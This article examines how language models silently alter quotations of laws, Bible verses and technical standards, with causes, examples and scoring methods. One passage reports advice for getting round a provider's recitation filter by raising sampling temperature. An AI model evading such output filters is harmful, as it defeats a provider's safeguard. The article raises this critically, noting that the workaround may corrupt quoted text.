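# Detecting silent changes when language models quote scripture, statutes and standards

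## What an exact quotation is and how one can fail unnoticed

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce long passages of well-known texts, and people use them to look up Bible verses, sections of law and clauses of technical standards. The exact wording of these authoritative texts carries religious, legal or technical force. Models sometimes make silent alterations, in which the quotation reads like the original and carries the right reference but differs from it in a word or two, with nothing to show the change.

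Suppose section 14(2) of a tenancy act reads, "The landlord shall return the deposit within thirty days." A tenant asks a chatbot for the subsection's exact text and receives, "The landlord may return the deposit within thirty days." The section number is right and the sentence sounds like a statute, so a tenant without the act open has no reason to doubt it and will probably conclude that the landlord has a choice.

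Courts do decide cases on the word "shall". In *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that "shall" usually marks a requirement, while "may" implies discretion. The law provided that the Department of Veterans Affairs "shall award" certain contracts to small businesses owned by veterans. The government argued for some discretion, as Howe reported in *Opinion analysis*, and lost unanimously. Replacing "shall" does not always matter so much. Raphael (2023), in *Henderson v. Commonwealth of Virginia*, noted that Virginia's higher courts generally read a "shall" addressed to public officials as closer to "should", unless the context suggests otherwise. The harm from one altered word depends on the provision and the jurisdiction, and a reader needs the true wording to work it out.

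### The three parts of an exact quotation

An exact quotation has a named passage, a reference edition (the identified, dated version of the text to check it against) and a claim of exactness. In *CLaw*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a prompt with all three to test how well models recite Chinese statutes. They asked for the original text of Article 1 of a law on protecting the Qinghai-Tibet Plateau, in the version of 26 April 2023, and only the content of the article. Without the date, an answer could be right for one version and wrong for another.

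Writers usually use quotation marks to show that a quotation is exact. According to the summary of the ruling in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc* (1991), a U.S. Supreme Court libel case about disputed quotations, "quotation marks indicate a verbatim reproduction" and add authority to a statement. Indented blocks and phrases such as "the text reads" also signal exactness. The question can signal it too. *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (2026), a test built on 3,165 provisions, includes an instruction to supply only the text of the relevant provision. When a model answers such a request with bare text, the reader will take that text as exact, even without quotation marks.

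In American publishing, writers should keep a quotation's wording but may generally adjust its punctuation, capitals and spelling to fit the surrounding sentence, according to CMOS Shop Talk's *Chicago Style Workout 13* (2017). Under the advice in The Chicago Manual of Style's *Quotations and Dialogue* column, writers who change a verb's tense must show the change in brackets. Legal writing is stricter. LawProse, a legal-writing adviser, warns lawyers against changing even a capital letter without marking it. A bracketed change is therefore not silent, but whether a changed comma counts as a silent change depends on who is quoting, what they are quoting and for whom.

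Older writers often followed different rules for quotation. Rabbinic authors frequently altered or paraphrased the biblical words they quoted, and *Automatic Detection of Complex Quotation Patterns in Aggadic Literature* (2025) sorts their quotations into four patterns. Even in the simplest pattern, where the biblical words run in sequence, a synonym or a different spelling may replace the original word. In the pattern named "Wave", outside material stands between pieces of the verse. Few readers would call this misquotation, because these writers were not claiming exactness in the modern sense. A chatbot makes that claim when it prints a verse in quotation marks with its chapter and verse number.

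### Silent alteration and its neighbours

A model can fail to quote a passage in several ways, which need different remedies. Xu and colleagues published failures by DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, that show the differences.

| Outcome | What the user receives | Example from DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Silent alteration | The named passage with some wording changed | Patent Law, Article 20(1): "procedures, time limits" became "specific measures" |
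| Invented passage | Text that matches no provision | Exit and Entry Administration Law, Article 48: a rule for people stranded by disasters or equipment failure, in place of one on permanent residents' papers |
| Wrong number | The wording of another provision | Administrative Litigation Law, Article 25: a request for paragraph 3 brought back paragraph 4 |
| Outdated version | The wording of an earlier edition | Securities Law, Article 82 as of 2014, with web search on: the 1998 text about takeover reports, in place of a ban on misusing public funds to trade securities |
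| Refusal | No provision at all | A tariff law of April 2024: the model declined and gave July 2024 as its knowledge cutoff |

Someone who looks up the stranded travellers or the takeover reports will probably see quickly that the subject is wrong. The patent example is harder to catch because the topic, the article number and most of the words are right. The model reproduced the article's first sentence exactly, then gave the State Council (China's cabinet) power over "specific measures", where the law mentions procedures and time limits.

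Some cases do not fit neatly into the table's categories. Asked for Article 63 of the Road Traffic Safety Law, the model supplied all of Article 62 and then Article 63. Every sentence was genuine, but a reader would take Article 62 for part of Article 63, so this counts as a silent alteration by addition. In another case, the model recited Article 172 of the Criminal Procedure Law correctly, then added reworked fragments of other articles. In one fragment, seized property goes to the court, whereas under the law it goes to the state treasury. These added sentences are close to invention. A workable rule is to call the output an alteration if most of it still corresponds to the named passage, and an invention if it corresponds to no provision. The exact boundary depends on the method of comparison.

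Outdated text needs a separate test, because a checker who has only the current law would mark an exact quotation of last year's version as altered and misidentify the cause of the error. Article numbers can also change between versions. The takeover rule that DeepSeek-R1 returned was Article 82 in 1998 and became Article 89 in the 2005 revision.

A paraphrase labeled as such makes no claim to be exact, so it cannot fail as an exact quotation, but an unlabeled one can be mistaken for a quotation. The recitation task in *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark built around German public-law examinations, includes a prompt for the exact current wording, with the most detailed available summary as a fallback. The same prompt rules out warnings and introductions. A model that follows all of these instructions could return an unlabeled summary, and the user would have to guess whether it was the exact wording.

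### Why readers miss it

A changed quotation is hard to notice when it still reads fluently. A dictionary check won't flag "may" in place of "shall", for example, because both are real words. *An Annotated Dataset of Errors in Premodern Greek* (Brooks, Haubold and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar problem with errors in old books. Software that converts page images into text tends to garble words, and a dictionary check flags the nonsense. Many copyists' errors make sense, so readers missed them for centuries. The team had a specialist label suspicious words in the works of Michael Psellos, an eleventh-century Byzantine author, and then tested several automatic detectors on them. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the strongest detector scored 0.75 for errors made in digitising the printed books and only 0.59 for copyists' errors. Part of that gap may come from the labels,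 since the specialist could check digitisation errors against a printed page but had to argue for the copyists' errors from grammar and parallels. The experiment concerns human copying and applies to chatbots only by analogy.

A model may also notice a changed word and still accept it. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) includes a case in which a model had to judge whether a sentence represented its source correctly. The sentence had "device learning" where the source had "machine learning". The model noted the difference but called it "a minor typo" and passed the sentence as correct. In a quotation of law or scripture, a swapped word like this would be enough to make the quotation wrong.

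### How a model comes to output a text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every possible next token; the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole passage of *n* tokens is therefore a product:

P(passage) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

with every factor also depending on the user's request. Long products shrink fast. If a model gave each correct token a probability of 99%, a passage of 100 tokens would come out whole only about 37% of the time. (The figure is an illustration, not a measurement.)

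The wording of a quotation also depends on how the software picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same request should produce the same wording, including any mistakes. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so two people who ask for the same verse can get different wording.

Models learn these probabilities from enormous collections of text, and in doing so they retain some passages. Researchers call this memorisation. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual test, in which a researcher supplies the opening of a training passage and checks whether the model continues it word for word. A looser test, for approximate memorisation, allows some edits, up to a threshold that depends on the length of the text.

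A model can pass the loose test far more often than the strict one. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives figures for Llama 2 70B, an older open model from Meta, on a passage from Virginia Woolf's *Orlando*. The exact continuation had a probability of 0.000746, or about one in 1,340, while all continuations within five edits of it had a combined probability of 0.408, or about four in ten. *FictionalQA* (2025) reports that models very often learn the facts in a document without memorising any of it verbatim, so a model may answer questions about a section of law correctly and still be unable to quote it.

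A language model can quote a text by recitation or by copying from context. In recitation, it produces the text from what it learned in training. In copying from context, the text is already in the model's input because a user pasted it in or a program put it there. Transcribing a page image is also copying, but the model has to make out the words in the picture. Retrieval turns a recitation task into a copying task by having a search system fetch documents and add them to the input.

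Copying can introduce errors because the model generates copied text token by token, like any other text, unless developers add a separate tool that inserts the source directly. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), a study of models working from a supplied document, includes among its error types replacing "confirmed" or "proved" with weaker verbs such as "suggests" or "alleges". Retrieval can also fail before copying starts. In the Securities Law case, DeepSeek-R1 found a web page dated December 1998 and used it for a question about 2014. More careful copying would not have helped, because the error was in the choice of source.

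### Some words from the study of manuscripts

Before printing, copyists altered texts by mistake, or on purpose to suit their readers, and later copyists passed the changes on (Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau, 2025, *On the Transmission of Texts*). Scholars who trace these changes define their terms in an online glossary, the *Parvum lexicon stemmatologicum*. A witness is any existing instance of a text, and the glossary's *Witness* entry also allows for indirect witnesses, such as translations and paraphrases. A model output that reproduces a verse can therefore serve as a witness. An exemplar is the text from which someone made a copy, and that copy often became the exemplar of the next (entry *Exemplar*). A variant is a reading that differs from those of other witnesses at the same place, and the term leaves open which reading is the error (entry *Reading, variant*). A stemma is a tree-like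 diagram of which copies descend from which, and the glossary stresses that it represents a hypothesis. Manuscript scholars usually lack the original and must infer it, while someone checking a chatbot usually has a reference edition to hand. The neutral term "variant" is still useful for checking a chatbot, because an apparent error may turn out to be the correct reading of another edition.

### Why scripture, statutes and standards are different tests

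The three kinds of text are difficult to check for different reasons. Scripture changes little but exists in many forms. Most printed Qurans follow the same reading of the Arabic, so a checker can compare an Arabic quotation with that text almost letter by letter. The wording of an English Bible verse depends on the translation. Psalm 23 opens with "I shall not want" in the King James Version and "I lack nothing" in the New International Version. Either is a correct quotation if the translation is named, but a verse that begins in one translation and ends in the other is a misquotation.

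Statutes are hard to quote exactly because they change over time. The 306 Chinese national laws that Xu and colleagues collected came in 424 versions, and an amendment can give a rule a new number and assign its old number to a different rule. Test builders also confuse the numbers. In *CLaw*, the answer key for one question about the Administrative Litigation Law presents a sentence as Article 11, but the commentary beside it assigns the same sentence to Article 12.

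Technical standards also come in dated editions, and their drafters use a small set of verbs with fixed meanings. The drafting rules of ISO/IEC, the two main international standards bodies, distinguish requirements, recommendations and permissions. According to Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), "shall" marks a rule that allows no deviation, while "should" recommends one possibility among several. Changing one word can therefore turn a requirement into a recommendation.

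Access is the larger obstacle, because many standards are copyrighted and have to be bought. ISO and IEC allow even the rulebook for their own technical work to be copied only for preparing ISO and IEC documents, unless they agree otherwise in writing (ISO/IEC, 2026). Such restrictions may leave fewer copies for a model to learn from, and they make it hard for researchers to publish a test with its correct answers. An engineer who gets a clause from a chatbot may have to buy the standard to check whether the chatbot quoted it correctly.

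## Why a model changes wording it has learned

The best-tested explanation for why a model reproduces one text exactly and changes another is the number of copies of each text in the training data. Other possible causes are competing editions, corrupted copies, a weak link between a citation number and its text, random sampling, and training or filters that discourage verbatim output. Most of the experiments used novels, web pages or invented biographies, so applying their results to scripture and law takes some inference.

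### Too few copies

Outsiders rarely know how often a text occurred in a commercial model's training data, so Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained their own models for *Hubble*. They removed accidental copies of their test passages from the training data, then inserted each passage 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, choosing the number at random.

In one test, Wei and colleagues used pairs of sentences with the same meaning and included only one of each pair in the training data. Once the data contained about four copies of a sentence, the models gave it a higher probability than its paraphrase. Models needed more copies to reproduce a text exactly. In a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), four copies of a Wikipedia passage made the passage measurably more probable, but exact continuations became more common only from 16 copies. Silent alterations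 seem especially likely between those two thresholds, when a model has only partly learned the wording, but this is a guess because Wei and colleagues did not examine the altered outputs.

Sixteen copies is not a general threshold. The same number of copies left a weaker memory when the team trained on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, and larger models needed fewer copies than smaller ones. Memory of passages that appeared only in the first quarter of training had faded by the end, while passages that appeared only in the last quarter left a stronger memory than passages spread throughout.

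*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) found that the recovery rate for email addresses from Enron, a company whose internal mail is public, rose steeply with repetition. Over 63 runs, the researchers recovered 3 of the 1,806 addresses that occurred once in the training data and 1,191 of the 4,422 that occurred 50 times or more. The rate barely changed up to 13 occurrences, then climbed quickly. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) found a smoother pattern, in which memorisation grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of repetitions, so going from 10 copies to 100 adds about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The choice of measure may explain some of the difference. An email address, like an exact quotation, is either right or wrong, whereas the overlap between two long passages can grow gradually.

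Models also sometimes reproduce text that seems to have appeared only once in their training data. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on what happens during training, attributes many of these cases to reconstruction, where the model can generate text it hasn't stored because the text follows a template or a frequent pattern. Statutes contain many such patterns, so a model could rebuild a section from standard legal phrasing and get nearly every word right. Its errors would most likely occur where the drafters departed from that phrasing.

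### Competing editions

A verse in several translations or a statute in several versions gives a model many near-copies of one text. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much such copies contribute to memorization. They wrote artificial passages of 100 tokens, trained four open models further on the passages and altered copies of them, and calculated how many exact copies would have produced the same memorization. A copy with 10 tokens replaced counted for 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, and one with half its tokens replaced counted for 0.13 to 0.19. It made little difference whether the replacement words kept the meaning, which suggests that the models memorized the shared words more than their meaning.

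Near-copies are also common. In SlimPajama, a large training collection with duplicate documents already removed, a passage with 1,000 exact copies had on average another 3,000 copies with about a tenth of their tokens changed.

Two similar translations should therefore strengthen a model's memory of the words they share. Shilov and colleagues did not test which wording a model produces where the copies disagree, but how models learn suggests an answer. If 60 copies of a clause have "shall" and 40 have "must", training pushes the model's probabilities towards those frequencies, so, other things being equal, "shall" would get about 60%. Greedy decoding would then always quote the majority edition, even if it is a superseded version of a statute. Sampling could start a Bible verse in one translation and finish it in another.

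Some evidence from a real book fits this account. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues studied how Meta's Llama 2 models continue passages from *The Great Gatsby*. They added up the probabilities of all the continuations they could find within five token edits of the book's text, then calculated the exact text's share of the total. The largest model had learned far more of the novel than the smallest, but much of what it added was inexact. The exact text's share was 27.5% for the typical passage that the smallest model could reproduce, and 12.9% for passages that only the largest model could reproduce.

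The variants differed from the book in spelling, punctuation and minor syntax. The team suggested that the models might have trained on several editions or learned how English usually varies, and left the cause for later work. Model size did not always have the same effect, and on Wikipedia articles the share of exact copies rose slightly in larger models from another family, OLMo 2. Competing editions remain a proposed cause with some indirect support.

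A near-match could also be luck, since any fluent continuation shares some words with the original. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) describes the safeguard of claiming memorisation only when the probability exceeds a threshold set on text outside the training data. Cooper's team ran a similar check on Wikipedia articles written after OLMo 2's training data ended and found almost no matches.

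### Corrupted copies

Scanning errors from digitised books end up in training collections. In *Is Agentic Philology an Oxymoron?*, a talk about the Latin texts in such collections, Burns put the number of errors in the billions. This shows that damaged copies exist, but not that they change what a model quotes.

Scattered damage to a passage may interfere with memorization less than one would expect. When Shilov and colleagues inserted one random token after every 20 tokens of a passage, the damaged copy still counted as 0.83 of an exact copy. With ten random tokens at each point, it counted as 0.70. Scanning errors tend to fall in different places in different copies, while the correct reading repeats, so a model should usually learn the correct reading.

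The risk is greater if a text exists online only in one bad scan, or if many sites have reposted the same bad scan. A model would then learn the misprint along with the rest of the text. Researchers could test this by using Wei and colleagues' method to plant a passage with one fixed misprint, but for now corrupted copies are only a proposed cause.

### A weak link between number and text

The usual memorisation test supplies a provision's opening words, but someone looking up the law rarely does. A request for "section 14(2)" is a much poorer cue, because almost every long act has a section 14. A model could therefore have learned the provision well and still fail to recall it when given only the number.

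Wei and colleagues' biographies of invented people offer a rough parallel. When the prompt supplied most of a person's other details, the 8-billion-parameter model identified a missing detail almost every time after 16 copies. When the prompt gave only the name, accuracy was much lower. A section number is probably a worse cue than a name, since so many provisions share it. A direct test would be to request each provision twice, once by number and once by its opening words. Without such a test, a weak link between the section number and the wording is only a plausible explanation.

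### Random sampling

Sampling can change the wording of a passage that a model has memorised. Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 1 13B, an early Meta model, 50 tokens of *The Great Gatsby* and calculated the probabilities of different versions of the next 50. The exact text had a probability of 0.143, while versions within five edits of it, including the exact text, had a combined probability of at least 0.716. On average, out of every seven answers, about one would be exact, at least four would contain a few small changes, and at most two would differ more.

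Turning off sampling would not have fixed this passage. Greedy decoding produced a slightly altered version, which had a probability of 0.148, so a user would have received the same wrong text every time. Only sampling can produce the correct token when it is the model's second most probable, but sampling also adds errors where the correct token is the most probable.

Repeating a request is of limited help in finding the exact text. Xiong and colleagues describe a measure of memorisation based on the chance that a passage appears at least once in *n* attempts. For this passage, ten attempts would include the exact text about 79% of the time. But a user without the book could not tell which attempt was exact, and picking the most frequent answer would slightly favour the altered version. Sampling is a tested cause of changed wording, at least for novels and older open models.

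### How small errors compound

If each token is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, a passage of *n* tokens is exact with probability *p*ⁿ. A 300-token passage is therefore exact about 74% of the time when *p* is 0.999, and about 5% of the time when *p* is 0.99. To quote 300 tokens exactly 99% of the time, a model must make no more than about one error per 30,000 tokens.

The formula is useful as a warning but predicts poorly, because tokens are not independent and a wrong word changes what follows. After writing "may" for "shall", a model might return to the original wording or continue with a sentence that fits "may" better. Errors can therefore cluster. Suppose a model produces ten quotations of 300 tokens each and gets 99% of the tokens right, which leaves 30 errors. If the errors are independent, probably none of the quotations will be exact, but if all 30 fall in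 one quotation, the other nine will be.

The risk also varies from word to word. Cooper and colleagues point out that for a model to have even a one-in-a-thousand chance of reproducing a 50-token passage exactly, the geometric mean of the token probabilities must be about 0.87, and at most three tokens can have a probability as low as 0.1. So a memorised passage consists mostly of near-certain tokens, with a few places where the model could plausibly produce a different word. Testers should count exact passages instead of estimating their number from word accuracy.

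### Training that discourages copying

Developers have reasons to reduce verbatim output, including copyright and privacy. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, trained models to prefer paraphrases of the text they had memorised. They took a million web documents, gave the model the first 64 tokens of each and compared its next 32 tokens with the real continuation. They kept the 16,000 segments that the model reproduced best, and had a larger model rewrite each one in different words. For each memorised segment *x* and its paraphrase *y*, training then reduced this quantity:

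−log σ( β log[π(y) / π₀(y)] − β log[π(x) / π₀(x)] )

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the model before this training, β is a scaling factor, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The quantity falls when the paraphrase gains probability relative to the original wording.

Chen and colleagues then tested unprompted copying separately from quotation on request. For the copying scores, they gave the model the opening of a web or book passage. For the quotation score, they named a public-domain book or poem and asked for its text. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model reproduced more than half of the original wording in order. Tulu 3 is a version of Llama 3.1 trained to follow instructions.

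| Model | Web passages copied | Book passages copied | Quotations on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.4 | 15.6 | 26.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with ParaPO | 21.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 19.9 | 1.2 | 28.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B with ParaPO | 15.7 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B with switchable ParaPO, copying allowed | 16.1 | 0.4 | 27.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B with switchable ParaPO, copying discouraged | 7.6 | 0.6 | 10.5 |

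Ordinary instruction training greatly reduced copying from books without hurting quotation on request. Basic ParaPO nearly eliminated both. A switchable version, which also mixed in general training examples, taught the model to obey a "Copying: Yes" or "Copying: No" line in its instructions. With copying allowed, the model quoted almost as well as before, so the training had evidently suppressed the memorised wording without erasing it.

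ParaPO mainly broke up long runs of copied words. When Llama 3.1 wrote speeches, 22.3% of its 11-word sequences also occurred in a large reference collection, and ParaPO cut this to 13.7%. The share for five-word sequences hardly changed, from 97.9% to 97.5%, but it had little room to fall because nearly any ordinary five-word phrase occurs somewhere in a collection that big. Chen and colleagues speculate that the model learns to depart from a memorised text once it has produced a long stretch of it.

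That habit would be harmless in a speech but a serious fault in a statute. Changing one word in ten is enough to remove every 11-word match, and the result would still look like the original law. The experiment did not check for this kind of damage, and an answer can pass its quotation score with many words changed. It also covered only models of up to 8 billion parameters and does not show how commercial providers train their chatbots. ParaPO shows that training can suppress quotation, but it is still an inference that such training also makes models silently alter authoritative texts.

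The switchable version is more promising for texts that need exact quotation, because a legal or religious application could turn copying on. But a switch can only restore wording the model has learned.

### Filters that stop recitation

Some providers also check a model's output as the model generates it. Google lists RECITATION among the reasons its software may stop generating text, and describes it as a response "flagged for unauthorized citations". The filter can also block legitimate work. In *finishReason*, a post on Google's developer forum, the maker of a legal assistant reports that the filter repeatedly cut off answers about contracts, leases and police reports that users had uploaded. In *RECITATION just started out the blue*, Martin_Phee describes the same problem with freely available documents from the U.S. Food and Drug Administration, a day after processing 3,000 files without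 trouble. These are individual complaints, so they do not show how often the filter blocks legitimate work.

Developers can see when the filter cuts off an answer, but the workaround could introduce errors they don't notice. Google's *Troubleshooting guide* advises developers who hit the filter to make the prompt as unusual as possible and "use a higher temperature". A higher temperature makes sampling more random, so the model picks less probable tokens more often. For a memorised text, that will usually make the exact wording less likely. A statute could then get past the filter because the model has changed its wording. This follows from how sampling works, but none of these pages reports a test of it.

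### Why fluency and confidence are poor guides

An altered quotation can be as fluent as an exact one. It may even read more smoothly if the original is archaic or awkward and the model shifts it towards more common wording. Models also tend to correct sources to match facts they have learned. Both kinds of change can affect text that the user has supplied.

The model's own probabilities are not a much better guide. They measure how expected a wording is, and a wording can be expected because it is correct, because it appears in another edition or because it is the more common phrase. Cooper and colleagues found 1,606 passages of *The Great Gatsby* for which the largest Llama 2 model had less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the exact text but a better chance of producing something within five edits of it. For 1,289 of these, the model could not produce the exact text because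 the software sampled only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, and the book's token was not always among them. Near-exact versions of one passage still had a combined probability of 0.863.

Many of these differences were trivial. In one passage, the model gave a probability of 0.777 to text that differed from the book only by a space after a dash. The results show that a model can give a high probability to inexact wording, but they don't measure how often it does so for a "may" that should be a "shall".

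Low probability is also an unreliable sign that a model has lost a text. When Chen and colleagues compared the same model before and after ParaPO on documents outside its training set, probability tended to fall most for the text that had been most probable. Much of that text was probably still in memory, since the switchable version could bring quotations back.

None of this is a calibration study in the strict sense. A model is well calibrated if about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. To test this for quotations, a tester would have to request many passages, record the model's confidence in each and count how many were exact.

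## Comparing a quotation with its source

Checking a quotation takes six steps: fix the reference edition, extract the quoted words, normalise both texts, align them, list the differences and compute rates. The edition has to be fixed first because a tester who has already seen the output could pick the edition that makes the model look best. The reference also needs proofreading, since an error in it makes correct quotations look wrong. In *The Hidden Cost of Digits*, a study of how researchers score speech recognition, Kacprzak and Fraś (2026) dropped two of 130 recordings because the reference transcripts did not match the audio.

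Models often surround a quotation with an introduction, a verse number or a comment, which makes the quotation harder to extract. If a ten-word introduction stays attached to an accurately quoted 20-word provision, the checker will count ten wrong words. One solution is to make the model put its quotations in a marked field. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verifiable by Construction*, which tested 14 models on 222 questions about clinical guidelines. The models had to follow each claim with a marker that named a section and contained a short quote from it, and a program then looked for the quote in that section.

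That kind of search can't detect words missing from either end of a quote. "Keep any part of the deposit" appears word for word in a rule that a landlord may not keep any part of the deposit. So if a quote is presented as a whole provision, the checker should compare it with the whole provision, up to its real end rather than a fixed number of tokens. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* used fixed lengths, so a changed punctuation mark or hyphen could shift the end of the passage and create a second difference there.

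### Aligning the two texts

Alignment pairs up the words of the two texts so that one missing word does not make every later word look wrong. The usual method finds the minimum edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. In the table below, the reference is "shall return the deposit" and the output is "may return deposit". Each cell gives the fewest edits needed to turn the reference words down to that row into the output words up to that column.

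| | (nothing) | may | return | deposit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | **0** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| shall | 1 | **1** | 2 | 3 |
| return | 2 | 2 | **1** | 2 |
| the | 3 | 3 | **2** | 2 |
| deposit | 4 | 4 | 3 | **2** |

The top row and left column just count words. Every other cell takes the smallest of three values:

cell = min(cell above + 1, cell to the left + 1, cell to the upper left + c)

The first value is for deleting a reference word, the second for inserting an output word, and the third for pairing the two words, with c = 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. For example, where both words are "return", c = 0, so the cell takes the 1 from its upper left unchanged. One row down, deleting "the" raises the count to 2.

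The bottom right cell gives the total distance, which is 2. Following the bold cells back to the start shows that "may" replaced "shall" and that "the" was dropped. Sometimes two paths have the same total distance. The total is still correct, but the list of differences depends on which path the software follows, so testers should use the same tie-breaking rule throughout.

### Turning differences into scores

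The strictest score is exact match:

exact match = passages identical to their reference after normalisation / all passages tested

Word error rate measures how much of the text changed. As Kacprzak and Fraś define it, with S substitutions, D deletions, I insertions and N words in the reference:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

The example above has two edits and four reference words, so its word error rate is 50%. Insertions can push the rate above 100%.

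Character error rate uses the same formula with characters in place of words. Changing "shall" to "may" takes four character edits, and removing "the" with its space takes four more, so the rate is 8/24, or 33%. Character rates are usually lower than word rates because a wrong word often shares letters with the right one. In *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (2024), the average error rate was 5.1% for characters and 10.2% for words.

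ROUGE-L, a score designed for summaries, uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. *Out of the BLEU* (2022), a study of scores for computer-generated code, gives these formulas, with equal weight on precision and recall:

recall R = LCS / words in the reference
precision P = LCS / words in the output
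F = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a tenancy act contains this 20-word provision: "A landlord may not keep any part of the deposit to pay for ordinary wear to carpets, walls or furniture." A model drops "not". The other 19 words survive in order, so the LCS is 19. Precision is 19/19 = 1, recall is 19/20 = 0.95, and F is 1.9/1.95, or about 0.974. The output now gives the landlord a right that the law denies. A harmless change, swapping "carpets" and "furniture", gets worse scores:

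| Change | Word error rate | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-L F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" dropped | 5% | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.974 |
| "carpets" and "furniture" swapped | 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Averaging scores across quotations makes the problem even harder to see. If a model drops "not" from five such provisions and quotes 95 others perfectly, its average ROUGE-L is still about 0.999.

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) introduced a metric of the same name for judging translations and image captions. The metric compares meanings instead of spellings. A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the token and its context. For recall, the software finds the most similar output token for each reference token and averages those similarities. For precision, it does the reverse. It then combines the two scores with the same F formula.

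BERTScore's designers wanted it to count "consumers prefer imported cars" as a good match for "people like foreign cars". A quotation checker should treat that rewording as a failure. BERTScore also handles negation badly. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes earlier tests in which scores stayed relatively high when a sentence was negated but fell for other kinds of change.

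The scores are hard to interpret because even unrelated sentences can score well above zero. Developers can correct for this by measuring the average score *b* of random sentence pairs and reporting (score − b) / (1 − b). If *b* were 0.85, a raw score of 0.97 would become 0.80. Text preparation also affects scores, and *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found that they could shift depending on how very common words and punctuation were treated.

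In Chen and Ou (2026), *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion*, BERTScore and the rate of exact copying ranked two models in opposite order. The models had to draft education plans from interviews and include quotes from the parents. Gemini-3-Flash-Preview copied 13 of its 32 quotes exactly, while a small model trained for the task copied 17 of 21. But Gemini's quotes had a slightly higher BERTScore. Part of the reason may be that BERTScore covered only the main quote and compared it with the one the experts had chosen, so the score also depended on which quote the model chose.

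### The silent alteration rate

None of these scores takes account of whether the model claimed to be exact. The silent alteration rate does:

silent alteration rate = altered passages presented as exact / all passages presented as exact

Neither count includes refusals or labelled summaries. The denominator includes invented passages, wrong provisions and outdated versions that the model presents as exact, but these are different failures and need their own rates.

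A model can improve in accuracy while its silent alteration rate gets worse. Suppose a tester sends the same 1,000 requests to an older and a newer model (the counts are invented):

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 600 | 800 |
| Silently altered | 30 | 120 |
| Invented, outdated or wrong provision, presented as exact | 20 | 30 |
| Refused or labelled as a summary | 350 | 50 |
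| Accuracy over all requests | 60% | 80% |
| Silent alteration rate | 30/650 = 4.6% | 120/950 = 12.6% |

The newer model answers many requests that the older one refused and gets most of them right, but it alters four times as many passages. Someone who can't check the source is more likely to be misled by an answer from the newer model.

Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong*, found a real case of this with pizza orders. They trained small models to turn customers' orders into structured data, compared six output formats, and classed every result as correct, silently wrong, unreadable by the software, or refused. The restaurant knows to ask again after an unreadable output or a refusal, but a silent error results in the wrong pizza. The table shows the results for three formats with the larger of their two models, Qwen3.5-0.8B. The last column is calculated from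 their figures and excludes visible failures, as the silent alteration rate does.

| Output format | Correct | Silently wrong | Unreadable or refused | Silently wrong among accepted orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled fields ("extra=cheese") | 85.9% | 11.6% | 2.6% | 11.9% |
| Symbols ("+cheese") | 79.7% | 8.3% | 12.1% | 9.4% |
| Plain words ("extra cheese") | 87.5% | 4.5% | 8.0% | 4.9% |

Labelled fields were more accurate than symbols but produced more silent errors. Plain words had the highest accuracy and the fewest silent errors, so accuracy and safety don't have to conflict. The experiment did not involve quotations, but the four-way count is easy to apply to them.

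A low silent alteration rate can also come from refusing nearly everything. A model that quotes one famous verse correctly and declines 999 other requests has a rate of zero. Testers should therefore report the share of requests answered along with the rate, and compare two models on the requests that both answered.

### Choices that change the result

Punctuation and letter case can account for much of a measured error rate. *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* reports an average word error rate of 21.8% with no normalisation and 11.3% with capitals and punctuation ignored. Punctuation can also affect a comparison between models. Of the interview quotes that Chen and Ou collected, GPT-5.4 copied 46.9% exactly and Gemini 40.6%, but both reached 59.4% with punctuation ignored.

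Normalisation can reverse the ranking of two models. Zhang and colleagues accepted a clinical quote if it matched the source exactly, matched after they standardised details such as capitals, spacing, dashes and list bullets, or left out words and marked the gap with an ellipsis. On exact matches alone, gpt-4.1-mini beat claude-haiku-4.5 by 55.8% to 44.8%. With all three kinds of match, claude-haiku-4.5 led by 69.0% to 66.2%.

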